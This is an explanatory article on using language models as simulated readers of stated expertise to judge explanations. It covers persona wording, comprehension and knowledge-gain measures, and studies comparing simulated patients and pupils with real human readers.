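# Simulated readers of stated expertise for evaluating explanations

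## What a simulated reader is and how understanding is measured

A simulated reader is a language model instructed to read a text as a described person would, then rate it, comment on it or answer questions about it. Writers and researchers use them to judge explanations. Suppose a hospital drafts a one-page account of a drug trial for its patients. An editor pastes the page into a chatbot and adds, "You are an adult with no medical training. Read this and rate, from 1 to 5, how easy it was to understand." The model returns a 4, perhaps with a remark that "anticoagulant" needs explaining. The editor adds an explanation and prints the page.

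The persona prompt is the instruction that describes the person. The reader's stated expertise is the level of knowledge or skill that the prompt assigns, such as "no medical training", "fifth-grader" or "cardiologist". This expertise is only stated, because the model can define an anticoagulant whichever person the prompt describes. The 4 is therefore useful to the hospital only if patients without medical training would have answered in much the same way. Checking this requires giving the same page and questions to those patients and the simulated reader.

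Editors have good reasons to want the shortcut. Medical writers spend more than 165 minutes on the average plain-language summary, according to research that *ReLay* (2026) cites, and language models can cut the drafting time by over 40%. Only 5.1% of leading health journals give authors written instructions for such summaries, so drafts come quickly but there is little agreement on what a good one looks like. The older automatic check is a readability formula such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which calculates a school grade from sentence and word length and gives a text the same score whoever will read it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared eight traditional readability metrics with human judgments of plain-language summaries. Six of them, including Flesch-Kincaid, had a Pearson correlation below 0.3 with those judgments (1 is perfect linear agreement, 0 is none).

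### One summary, different readers

That last defect matters because people who know a subject respond differently to the same simplification than people who don't. August, Lo and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Know Your Audience*, using three experiments with 199, 191 and 203 paid online participants. They took ten research papers that had been widely discussed on Reddit's science forum and summarized each at three levels of complexity. The High version consisted of sentences taken almost unchanged from the paper. In the first experiment, a science writer wrote the Medium version for a college-educated adult and the Low version for a high-school student. GPT-3 wrote both versions in the second experiment, and GPT-3.5 wrote them in the third, with an instruction to explain difficult details instead of dropping them.

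Every participant read three summaries, one at each level, and rated each one from 1 to 5 on several scales right after reading it. Participants also rated their familiarity with the topic, from 1 (never heard of it) to 5 (has written research papers on it). The table shows how many points easier to read participants found the Low version than the High version. These differences are estimated with a statistical model that accounts for variation between participants and between papers.

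| Familiarity with the topic | Science writer | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5, details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.490* | 1.645* | 0.362* |
| 2 | 0.782* | 0.660* | 0.669* |
| 3 | 0.695* | 0.321 | −0.075 |
| 4 | 0.609 | −0.045 | 0.201 |
| 5 | no ratings | 0.093 | −0.327 |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.*

Newcomers gain a point and a half on a five-point scale from the simplest version, provided that it is also short. The gain disappears for people who know the topic well, though the first experiment is weak evidence of this. Its estimate at familiarity 4 is 0.609, which is not small, but 26 ratings are too few to distinguish it from zero. The GPT-3 experiment provides stronger evidence, with differences close to zero at familiarity 4 (165 ratings) and familiarity 5 (54 ratings).

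Plain text also had the drawback that the most knowledgeable participants skipped more of it. Each summary had five sections that participants had to click open, and this group left 0.68 more sections unopened in the Low version than in the High version in the first experiment, and 0.90 more in the second. Participants most often skipped the section on the study's limitations. August and colleagues report that the most knowledgeable participants skipped more of the Low version in all three experiments, but their table for the third shows no significant difference in skipping between Low and High at any level of familiarity.

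A useful simulated reader should reproduce the table. If the model is told that it has never heard of the topic, it should rate the Low version far above the High one, and if it is told that it knows the field, it should rate them about the same. A simulator that gives both versions the same ratings under either prompt misses a real difference in understanding. This is called flattening, and it can happen between levels of expertise or among people at the same level.

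### Ratings, comments and tests

The "understanding" scale in these experiments measured how confident participants felt that they had understood. Among newcomers in the first experiment, ratings were 1.160 points higher for Low than for High, which is a large effect on confidence. August and colleagues didn't test comprehension, so the effect on it is unknown, and they cite earlier work in which simplified summaries left readers overconfident.

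Clarity ratings are the easiest measure to collect from readers and the easiest to misinterpret. Comments are more useful to a writer because they identify specific passages to revise. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific fields compared original summaries with versions simplified by a language model. They favoured the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. However, they commented that generic paraphrases of terms such as "latent variables" and "NP-hard" made the text easier but less precise, and that some of the model's sentences were awkward or too chatty. Readers can only comment on confusion they have noticed, so someone who has confidently taken "relative risk" to mean "risk" will not complain about it.

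A comprehension test identifies that reader by asking questions with known answers. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified versions of 31 texts, from biomedical papers to law and finance, and then gave them multiple-choice questions. Simplification raised accuracy by about 4%. When participants could not look back at the text, accuracy fell by up to about 9% for both versions, but readers of the simplified version still scored higher.

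Taking the text away before asking questions separates what people retained from what they can look up. The same can be done with a model. In a design known as a memory bottleneck, the model writes a short record of the text, then answers using only that record.

### Knowledge gain

A test after reading still mixes what the text taught with what the reader knew already. The remedy is to set the same questions before and after. If *pre* and *post* are the shares of questions that a reader answers correctly each time, the knowledge gain is

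$$\text{gain} = \text{post} - \text{pre}$$

and the normalized gain, which the physicist Richard Hake popularized in 1998, divides this by the room that was left for improvement:

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

If a novice answers 2 of 10 questions correctly before reading an explanation and 7 afterwards, the raw gain is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The normalized gain divides this by the largest gain possible, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If an expert goes from 8 to 9, the raw gain is 0.1, which makes the explanation look nearly useless to experts. But the expert could improve by at most two questions, so the normalized gain is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The novice's raw gain is five times the expert's, but the novice's normalized gain is only 25% larger.

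Neither raw nor normalized gain is the right measure in every case. Raw gain measures how many facts got across. Normalized gain corrects for the ceiling but is unstable near it. For example, an expert who starts at 9 of 10 scores 1 by picking up the last question, 0 by missing it again, and −1 by slipping to 8. Normalized gain is undefined for a reader who starts with every answer right, because the formula divides by zero. The method of averaging also affects the result. The mean of the novice's and the expert's normalized gains is 0.5625, while the normalized gain of their mean scores (0.5 before, 0.8 after) is 0.6.

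Guessing distorts both, because a reader who knows nothing will get about half of a set of true-or-false questions right. *KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), whose metric for science news uses these formulas, gives each question an "I do not know" option. It scores that answer as wrong but records it separately, so it can distinguish a text that filled a gap in the reader's knowledge from one that corrected a false belief.

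The test before reading also checks whether a simulated reader's knowledge matches its stated expertise. If a simulated novice already answers 9 of 10 questions correctly, its score can rise by at most one question after reading, and that gain is weak evidence of how well the explanation would serve real novices.

### Comparing simulated readers with real ones

When simulated and real novices take the same test, the obvious comparison is the gap in mean accuracy, which is the average share of correct answers in one group minus the average share in the other. This gap is usually reported, but it can easily be small even when the two groups answer differently. Here is an invented example with ten questions, 100 simulated readers, and 100 real readers, half of them fairly strong and half weak.

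| Readers | Correct on questions 1–5 | Correct on questions 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 stronger real readers | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 50 weaker real readers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 simulated readers | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The real and simulated readers both averaged 6 out of 10. But no real reader scored exactly 6, and the simulated readers did best on the questions that the real readers found hard.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence catches the first of these failures. It compares two whole distributions of scores, here called P and Q. One forms their average, M, measures how far each of the two lies from M, and takes the mean of the two distances:

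$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each possible score, it multiplies the probability under P (or Q) by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the one under M, then adds up the products. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no score in common. In the example it is 1, and it would also be 1 if every simulated reader had scored 10, because the measure ignores how far apart the scores are. It can therefore supplement the gap in means but not replace it.

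Neither of these shows which questions people got wrong. To compare that, one computes the difficulty of each question for real and for simulated readers, then correlates the two lists. Confusingly, "difficulty" conventionally means the share of readers who answer correctly, so a high value marks an easy question. In the example, real readers answer each of the first five questions correctly 80% of the time and each of the last five 40% of the time. If the simulated readers' mistakes are spread evenly within each block of five, they answer each question in the first block correctly 40% of the time and each in the second 80% of the time, and the correlation is −1. This comparison may matter most to somebody revising an explanation, since the questions that readers miss show which passages failed.

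The sensible standard for a simulator is how closely two groups of real people match each other. They won't match perfectly, and a simulator shouldn't be expected to do better. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used reading-test answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They split the pupils into two halves by school class, so that no class contributed to both. One half was the target, and the other was a held-out human group, meaning real readers set aside to show how closely one human sample resembles another. The halves answered 68.7% and 66.1% of questions correctly, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. The divergence between their score distributions was 0.006, and their item difficulties correlated at 0.895. A correlation below 1 is expected because each half supplied only about 48 answers per question on average, which makes the percentage correct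 for each question imprecise.

Random answers to the same test produced item difficulties that correlated at 0.409 with the pupils' own, so a correlation of 0.4 on this test is very weak evidence that a simulator answers as pupils do. The random answers probably correlated this well because questions that require ticking every correct option and no others are hard for children and also hard to get right by guessing.

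Balog and Bakken deliberately created a real case like the invented example. They took simulated pupils' answers, nearly all of which were correct, and changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the mean score matched the children's. The spread of scores still differed, and the correlation between item difficulties for the two groups was near zero, because the random changes did not depend on which questions were hard.

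### Where the method comes from

From the 1980s, designers of tutoring software simulated students by writing rules by hand, including rules for the mistakes a student might make. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, a review by Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), says the trouble with these models was the labour of cataloguing every possible error. It also cites a survey of work from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half of the studies did not formally validate their simulated learners. A hand-written student had only the knowledge its designer put in, whereas a language model already knows most of the syllabus. The typical fault with language models is competence leakage, in which a simulated learner shows knowledge or reasoning that its assigned profile rules out.

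Role-play has been used to judge texts since early 2023. In *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 compare pairs of news summaries and vote for the better one in several roles. Three roles were fixed: a member of the general public, a critic and a news author. The model generated four more for each article, some defined by how much people would know about the events. For a report on a missing woman in Nevada, these included her family, residents of the state, and members of the public who had seen the story on national news. The pooled votes correlated with human judgments at 0.761 on average over three datasets, compared with 0.636 for the same model without roles and 0.705 with only the fixed roles. The human judges were annotators picking good and bad summaries, not people from the groups the model played,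 so the result supports using a varied panel to judge quality but doesn't show whether any single role read the summaries as the person it represented would have.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) re-ran four classic experiments with simulated participants who differed only in title and surname. Three produced much the same results as they had with people. In the fourth, participants estimated obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, and the most heavily trained models were too accurate. With one of them, most simulated participants answered all ten questions exactly right. Earlier models did not show this effect, which Aher and colleagues named hyper-accuracy distortion, and they suspected that it came from training models to be truthful. The shorter term hyper-accuracy is now used when a simulated reader scores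 far above the people it represents. Balog and Bakken call this "superhuman bias".

Their prompts assigned no level of knowledge, so the experiment could not show whether a persona would have limited the models. An anecdote in the same paper suggests it might not. When asked for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long a trip to the moon would take, GPT-4 wrote about a girl who uses her fingers and toes to divide 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

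## Writing the persona and collecting its answers

The hospital editor's persona, "You are an adult with no medical training", leaves nearly everything about the reader for the model to fill in. The editor also chose, perhaps without noticing, to paste in the whole page, ask for a rating, ask only once, and use the answer unchanged. Researchers make these choices more deliberately when they describe a reader, present the text, ask for a response, repeat the request and combine the answers. Any of these steps can change the final score even if the explanation stays the same.

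### Describing the reader

The quickest persona description to write is a bare label. Balog and Bakken told their models, "You are simulating a 5th-grade student in Norway taking a reading comprehension test." They asked for the answer that "a typical 10-11 year old student" would give and added that the student "may not always answer correctly". An evaluator can write this without knowing anything about fifth-graders, but the model then has to supply their vocabulary, background knowledge and mistakes.

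The word "typical" is also a problem, because a clear majority of the real pupils chose the right answer on most of the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions in this test. A model that always gave the most common answer would follow the instruction perfectly and still score far above the average pupil. This probably isn't the main reason for the prompt's near-perfect scores. Such a model would also miss the questions that most pupils miss, but the correlation between the models' item difficulties and the pupils' was only 0.24 to 0.33.

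A background attribute describes the reader by a fact about their life. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 read hospital discharge summaries with the persona "You are someone who has never received a college degree." Real people can report whether they have a degree, so the evaluator can find a matching human group. But the 47 participants without a degree ranged from three who had not attended high school to twelve with some college education. The attribute also leaves out medical knowledge, so a retired ambulance driver without a degree may understand a discharge summary better than a history professor.

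The third option is to list what the person can and cannot do. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026) uses profiles for low, medium and high chart literacy, a skill that correlates only weakly with general education. The low-literacy reader "rarely encounters charts or graphs", can read a simple bar chart, sometimes confuses axis labels with values, and does not know the word "correlation". The medium-literacy reader handles common charts but makes mistakes when comparing several data series. The high-literacy reader works with charts professionally and understands statistical significance. Each full prompt gives the role, the person's capabilities, style of reasoning and confidence, and the task.

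Panda tied the three levels to scores on an established 53-question test of chart reading. A low reader answers at most 27 questions correctly, as roughly the bottom sixth of test takers did. This makes the profile easier to check than a label, but it does not ensure that the model scores within the range. When shown the charts as images, the low persona answered 40 of the 53 questions correctly.

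A list of abilities can also make the evaluation circular. If an evaluator writes that the reader does not know "correlation", and the model then comments that the word needs explaining, the evaluator has learned nothing about the text. Writing a good list requires already knowing where readers get stuck, which is often what the evaluator hoped to find out.

A staged profile places the reader on a path from beginner to expert. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, simulated users for a chatbot that asks people about their expertise before it answers them. They used five stages from a 1980 model of skill acquisition by Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus:

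- A novice knows explicit facts, follows rules and is easily overwhelmed.
- An advanced beginner recognizes some situations but treats all information as equally important.
- A competent person makes a deliberate plan for sorting it.
- A proficient person sees at once what matters but still works out a response step by step.
- An expert does both by intuition.

These stages describe how people perform a skill, and some parts, such as emotional involvement in the outcome, have little to do with whether a person can follow a paragraph about telescopes. Cao and Huang therefore added lists of known and unknown concepts for each question. GPT-5 listed the concepts needed to understand the answer and marked the lowest stage at which a person would know each one. The simulated user knows the concepts up to its stage and is supposed not to know the rest. This lets one simulated user be a novice in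 quantum computing and an expert in another subject. But every novice has the same gaps on a given question, because GPT-5's lists define them. The human trials could not correct this, because ten graduate students in computer science and AI played all five stages from the same descriptions.

Adding detail to a persona does not necessarily make it more realistic. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Student Simulation for Metacognitive Cultivation*, generated random profiles of students with learning difficulties and found that some contradicted themselves. One profile combined an organized, detail-oriented personality type with a low score for conscientiousness. When asked about this, the model replied that planners and a routine helped the student refocus. A second model, which scored the simulation for consistency, accepted the explanation and gave it 7 out of 10. Human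 experts who interviewed the simulated student judged that its behaviour did not fit the profile.

### The choice of words

Panda gives three phrases that might describe the same weak chart reader: "difficulty reading charts", "limited experience with data visualization" and "a third-grade reading level". The first implies that the person has tried and struggled, the second could describe someone who might do well after a little practice, and the third concerns words more than charts. A model may answer differently under each phrase, and nothing about the target readers determines which one to use. Panda calls this a "researcher degree of freedom", meaning a decision left to researchers that can change the result. Panda argues that the wording can have this effect but doesn't measure it, since each literacy level had only one profile.

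Balog and Bakken measured two changes of wording. Translating the whole prompt into Norwegian lowered mean accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points in each of two models. They then described the pupil as a "below-average" reader who gets about two questions in three right. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between simulated and real pupils barely changed, from 27.9 to 27.7 percentage points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 28.5 to 7.3. An evaluator therefore can't assume that wording that works with one model will work with another. The second prompt also gave the model the real pupils' approximate score, which an evaluator without human data would not have.

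The freedom to choose a persona's wording is most dangerous when the evaluator already has human results. Someone who tries ten personas and reports the one whose answers come closest to those results has partly fitted the wording to chance features of that group of readers. It is safer to fix the wording before making the comparison, or to choose it with one set of readers and texts and test it on another.

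### Presenting the text

The model should get the text under the same conditions as the people it simulates. Ma and colleagues let their participants look back at the discharge summary while answering, so a prompt that contains the summary is a fair match. If the participants had answered from memory, the same prompt would have given the model an advantage.

Changing the format can remove the difficulty that the evaluator wants to measure. Panda presented each chart either as an image or as a written description that included the data values. The description gives the numbers, so the persona doesn't have to judge the height of a bar. With the descriptions, every persona answered at least 97% of the questions correctly.

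Earlier messages can also affect the model's answers. If the hospital editor pastes the revised page into the same chat, that chat still contains the first draft and the model's complaint about "anticoagulant", neither of which a patient who picks up the printed page would have seen. Starting a new conversation for each version avoids this.

### Answering as the reader or predicting the reader

An evaluator can ask the model to answer as the reader ("You are a patient with no medical training. Which answer do you choose?") or to predict how such readers would answer ("What percentage of patients with no medical training would choose the right answer?").

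To answer as the reader, the model has to set aside its own knowledge and make the patient's mistake itself. Excess knowledge should be less of a handicap when the model predicts how patients will answer, because it can use all its knowledge, including the right answer and the common misconceptions, much as an experienced teacher does when guessing how a class will do on a test. But a predicted percentage is less informative, because it does not show how a particular reader went wrong or whether the same patients missed the third and fourth questions. A prediction can also be wrong if the model has learned mistaken ideas about what novices find hard.

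Cao and Huang used both approaches, but for different questions. GPT-4o mini, playing the user, rated the chatbot's final answer from 1 to 5 for clarity, match with the user's level, completeness and accessibility, and the average became the comprehension score. GPT-5 then read the whole conversation as an outside judge and rated how satisfied the user would be. Asking a simulated novice to rate completeness is odd, since a real novice usually can't tell what an explanation has left out. Averaging can also hide a low completeness rating, since a 1 for completeness and 5s for the rest still average 4.

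Ma and colleagues' prompt mixes the two approaches. After assigning the persona, it instructs the model to "think of someone with your background and choose the correct answer". When a patient would misread the summary, the model can't both answer as the patient would and choose the correct answer. If it chooses the correct answer, the evaluator can't tell whether it predicted that the patient would understand the summary or just followed the instruction to answer correctly.

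The answer format also matters. One survey question was "Do you know your diagnosis?" People who answered yes were asked to type the diagnosis, but the prompt allowed the model to answer only with a letter. A "yes" from the model is therefore an unsupported claim to have understood.

### Why repeated samples are not different people

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Evaluators therefore often ask each question several times. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of words is. Panda collected ten responses per persona for each question at a temperature of 0.7, and found that the responses still varied less than human answers.

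Averaging more samples gives a steadier estimate, but an estimate of what this model does with this prompt. Suppose that x̄ is the average score over n samples. Its distance from the true average of the human readers has two parts:

$$\bar{x} - \mu_{\text{people}} = (\mu_{\text{persona}} - \mu_{\text{people}}) + \varepsilon$$

Here μ_persona is the score the average would approach with unlimited sampling, and ε is the random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 makes ε ten times smaller but doesn't change the term in brackets. Balog and Bakken created 1,198 simulated pupils, one for each real pupil in the target half, and ran the whole simulation three times. The mean accuracy hardly changed between runs, which shows that the result is stable. But the simulated pupils could all be wrong in the same way, since they all came from the same description.

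People also differ in consistent ways. A patient who doesn't understand percentages will get every question that involves them wrong, while another patient gets them all right. Repeated samples may not show this pattern, especially if the evaluator asks each question in a separate prompt. In the earlier invented test, every real reader scored either 9 or 3 out of 10. If a simulated reader had an independent 60% chance of getting each question right, about 90% of the samples would score between 4 and 8, a range in which no real reader scored. Raising the temperature would not fix this, because it adds randomness to each answer without giving any reader a consistent gap in knowledge.

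An evaluator who wants to simulate several people has to write a different description for each. Cao and Huang varied personality and decision-making style within each stage of expertise. This produces more varied conversations, but novices who share one list of unknown concepts still know the same things.

### Combining the answers

Suppose that r is 1 when reader s answers question q correctly and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can average these ones and zeros in three ways:

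$$\mu = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(s,q)\in R} r_{s,q} \qquad c_s = \frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{q\in Q_s} r_{s,q} \qquad d_q = \frac{1}{|S_q|}\sum_{s\in S_q} r_{s,q}$$

The first average, μ, covers all the responses, R. The second, c, is one reader's score on the questions they answered, and the third, d, is one question's difficulty. The average of the readers' scores can differ from μ when some readers answer more questions than others. If a fast reader gets 36 of 40 right and a slow one gets 5 of 10, 82% of all responses are correct, but the readers' average score is 70%. Balog and Bakken's pupils completed as many texts as they could in one session, so the researchers gave each simulated pupil the same questions as one real pupil.

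What the evaluator averages can matter more than how. In the following example, all of the results are invented. The hospital's page contains this passage:

> Within a year, 4 of every 100 patients who took a placebo had a stroke, compared with 2 of every 100 who took the drug. The drug halved the relative risk of stroke.

The editor writes two personas, "an adult with no medical training" and "a cardiologist", and samples each five times. Each time, the model rates how easy the passage is, from 1 to 5, and answers four questions:

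1. How many of every 100 patients on the drug had a stroke? (2)
2. How many fewer is that than on the placebo? (2)
3. Did the drug prevent a stroke in half of the patients who took it? (No)
4. If the drug halves a yearly risk of 10%, what does the risk become? (5%)

The simulated novice gives ratings of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4. It answers the first question correctly all five times, the second four times, the third never and the fourth twice. The simulated cardiologist gives four 5s and a 4, and answers every question correctly each time. The editor converts the ratings to a scale on which 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100, so that they can be compared with the test scores.

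| Persona (invented results) | Mean rating | Rating out of 100 | Correct answers | Test score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with no medical training | 4.2 | 80 | 11 of 20 | 55 |
| Cardiologist | 4.8 | 95 | 20 of 20 | 100 |
| Both together | 4.5 | 87.5 | 31 of 40 | 77.5 |

If the hospital prints any page that scores at least 80, this page passes on the combined ratings but fails on the combined test. Including the cardiologist also raises both combined scores, even though the page is for patients. With the novice alone, the rating barely passes and the test score is 25 points short.

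The most useful result for the editor is that the simulated novice got the third question wrong all five times. Preventing half of the strokes does not mean preventing a stroke in half of the patients, and the editor could easily make this clear by adding that the drug prevented 2 strokes for every 100 people who took it. The five identical mistakes came from one persona, so they are a reason to ask real patients the question, but they can't be used to estimate how many would get it wrong.

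## Clarity ratings compared with those of human readers

When a simulated patient rates a page 4 out of 5 for clarity, the editor needs to know whether real patients would give it the same rating, and whether patients who do so have understood the page. Ma and colleagues' hospital study addresses the first question. It used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date, but its task is very close to the editor's, and the team has since repeated the task with newer models.

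Of the 96 participants recruited online, 49 had a college degree. Each participant read three of four discharge summaries from intensive-care records. After each summary, they answered eight information questions, such as "Do you know your diagnosis?", and two perception questions about how clear and how difficult the text was. They rated difficulty on a five-option scale from "extremely easy" to "extremely difficult". GPT-4 answered the same questions under personas that stated the patient's education, gender, or how often they visited a doctor or emergency room.

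The four summaries were meant to cover every combination of short or long and easy or hard, but the long, hard one has only 41 words, compared with 34 in the short, hard one. With one text of each kind and so little difference in length, the study can't show how length affects the ratings.

### What the 88% measures

The table shows how often GPT-4's answers agreed with those of the matching human group.

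| Persona | Information questions | Perception questions |
|---|---|---|
| No college degree | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| College degree | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Male | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Female | 0.44 | 0.375 |
| Random answers | 0.278 | 0.267 |

The abstract describes the 0.88 as "accurate and actionable medical guidance 88% of the time". *Simulating the Patient's Perspective* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later version submitted to a medical journal, describes it as accurate interpretation of key medical information. Both are wrong, because the figure measures GPT-4's agreement with people. If most graduates misread an instruction, GPT-4 had to misread it in the same way to score a match. Some questions, such as whether anything in the summary is unclear or worrying, have no right answer.

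With four summaries, the eight information questions give 32 comparisons and the two perception questions give 8. All the persona figures in the table correspond to whole numbers of matches out of 32 or 8, so they probably show how often GPT-4's most common answer matched the group's most common answer. If so, the 0.88 is 28 matches out of 32, the 0.72 is 23 out of 32, and each 0.75 is 6 out of 8.

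The published journal article, *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), omits these percentages but compares answers by education. Its 99 participants have almost the same demographics as those in the 2025 table, so the human answers are probably the same in both. People with and without degrees had the same most common answer to 33 of the 40 questions. GPT-4 matched the graduates on 34 questions when it played a graduate, but matched people without degrees on only 29 when it played someone without a degree. The graduates' most common answers therefore predicted those of people without degrees better than the persona did.

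The gender figures are stranger, because men and women had the same most common answer to 35 of the 40 questions, yet GPT-4 matched one group on 31 of the 32 information questions and the other on 14. Since the two groups differed on at most 5 of those 32, GPT-4 must have changed its own answer on at least 12 when the stated gender changed. It is also unclear which group it matched on 31, because the 2025 table lists 58 men and 35 women and the 2026 table lists 58 women and 35 men.

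### Missing the readers who struggled

About 30% of people rated the long, hard summary "somewhat difficult" or "extremely difficult", but GPT-4 rated both long summaries only "extremely easy" or "somewhat easy". For the short, hard summary, GPT-4 mostly chose "neither easy nor difficult", while people used all five options. GPT-4's ratings clustered on one or two neighbouring options for each text.

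This is compatible with agreement of 0.75 because that figure compares only the most common answers. If "somewhat easy" is the most common human rating, a model that always chooses it gets a perfect score. The score leaves out the 30% of readers who struggled, whose feedback the editor needs most.

About 72 people read each summary, so the 30% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That range is still far from zero, so the small sample does not explain the result. Sample size is a bigger problem for comparisons between groups, especially those involving frequent emergency-room visitors, of whom there were three.

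Ma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 underestimated the difficulty because a model can process long texts without effort. But the long text has only seven more words than the short one, which seems too few to explain the error. Vocabulary might matter more, since the short, hard text mentions the duodenum and the drug pantoprazole, while the long one mostly uses everyday words. The long text's most obscure line is "NWB left lower extremity", which tells the patient to put no weight on the left leg.

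### Newer models

For the 2026 article, Ma and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each persona now combined education, gender, age, ethnicity and frequency of medical visits, and each model answered every question ten times per persona. The researchers counted the steps on the rating scale between the most common rating in each simulated group and the most common human rating. For comparison, they repeatedly split each human group into random halves and measured the distance between the halves. The table shows the average distance over the eight perception questions, where lower is better.

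| Simulated readers | No college degree | College degree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.63 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Two halves of the human group | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated graduates well. Its most common ratings were nearly as close to the real graduates' as one half of the graduates' were to the other half's. But it was the worst model at simulating people without a degree, because it overstated their difficulty. It usually rated all four summaries "somewhat difficult" for this group, whose own most common rating for each was "somewhat easy". GPT-4 had made the opposite error, missing difficulty that people reported, so an editor can't correct simulated ratings by subtracting a fixed amount.

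The more varied personas did not reproduce the spread of human opinion either. Two people with the same level of education gave the same rating only 37% to 38% of the time, but the models' ratings were still concentrated on one or two neighbouring options. Ma and colleagues then gave Sonnet and GPT-5.2 a single default persona and asked them, before answering, to explain how this person would interpret the text. On the long, hard summary, neither model chose the third or fourth option, with or without the explanation, although 23% of human ratings fell on those two options. The explanation did bring Sonnet's answers to the information questions on the short, hard summary closer to the human answers, reducing the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.085 to 0.029.

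Some measures reward this clustering. The article also reports the expected absolute distance, which is the average number of steps between a randomly chosen simulated answer and a randomly chosen human one:

$$\text{EAD} = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, |i-j|$$

Here p and q are the shares of simulated and human readers who choose each option. Suppose that 25% of people rate a text 1 for difficulty, 50% rate it 2 and 25% rate it 4. A simulator that reproduces these shares exactly has an expected distance of 1.125, because two randomly chosen people often disagree. A simulator that always answers 2 gets a better score, 0.75, although it misses every reader who found the text hard. This may be why Sonnet, playing graduates, scored 0.85 on the perception questions, lower than the 0.93 between two halves of the real graduates. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem because an exact copy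 always gets the best possible score.

### Admitting ignorance

A patient's "I don't know" gives the editor a better reason to revise a page than a rating of 3. In the 2025 study, the answer options for the questions about medication names, diagnosis and side effects were "Yes", "I don't know" and "Not provided". Some people chose "I don't know" for these questions, but GPT-4 never did. When asked which foods or activities to avoid, people said they didn't know more often than GPT-4, which tended to answer "Avoid strenuous exercise".

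Although that looks like overconfidence, GPT-4 did not consistently avoid answering "I don't know". On another question, it chose that answer more often than people, who tended to answer "Not provided". The study's discussion gives this question as "Do you know your diagnosis?", but the question in that position on the questionnaire is about other prescriptions.

The 2026 article reports that all four newer models chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" too rarely, but part of its evidence is doubtful. On the questions about medication, diagnosis and side effects, Sonnet chose option B almost every time for three of the summaries, while 54% to 87% of people chose C, "Not provided". Ma and colleagues interpret B as "Yes, identified" and conclude that the model overestimated how much patients could find. But their methods section lists the options as "Yes", "I don't know" and "Not provided",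 in the same order as the 2025 questionnaire, where B is "I don't know". If the order stayed the same, Sonnet chose "I don't know" too often on these questions, and the conclusion about them should be reversed.

The evidence from the question about other prescriptions does not have this problem. For two summaries, Sonnet always answered that the text gave other prescriptions, while 50% to 80% of people answered "Not provided". The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could express doubt only through their choice of letter.

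### Similar ratings, different understanding

Even a simulator that reproduced human ratings perfectly could recommend the wrong text. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written plain-language summaries and had GPT-4 write six more for each. One had no particular goal, four each targeted one of simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness, and one targeted all four.

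The readers were 150 online workers in the United States without medical training or graduate-level biology. They did not know who had written the summaries. After reading one, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the motivation, methods and results of the study it described, and rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. The summary then disappeared and they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they compared it with the original abstract and rated its informativeness, faithfulness and background information. This produced 1,346 complete sets of answers.

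Six GPT-4 versions and five ratings gave 30 comparisons with the human-written summaries. The only significant difference was that the version aimed at informativeness scored lower for background information. However, readers of the human-written summaries answered the multiple-choice questions significantly more accurately. Recall did not differ significantly. In contrast to the multiple-choice results, readability formulas scored all six GPT-4 versions as easier than the human-written summaries.

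A simulator that predicted these ratings perfectly would have rated the versions almost equally. An editor might then have chosen GPT-4's version because it was quicker to produce, and readers would have understood less.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The comparison between versions used all 1,346 sets of answers, although only 459 (34%) came from workers who passed an attention check and took a typical amount of time. Careless answers could have hidden small differences in the ratings, but they would also have made the test results noisier, and a difference was still visible there. More seriously, the human-written summaries had an unfair advantage if the test questions were based on them. The language model Llama 3 wrote the questions and the researchers checked them, but Guo and colleagues don't specify whether it worked from the summaries or the abstracts.

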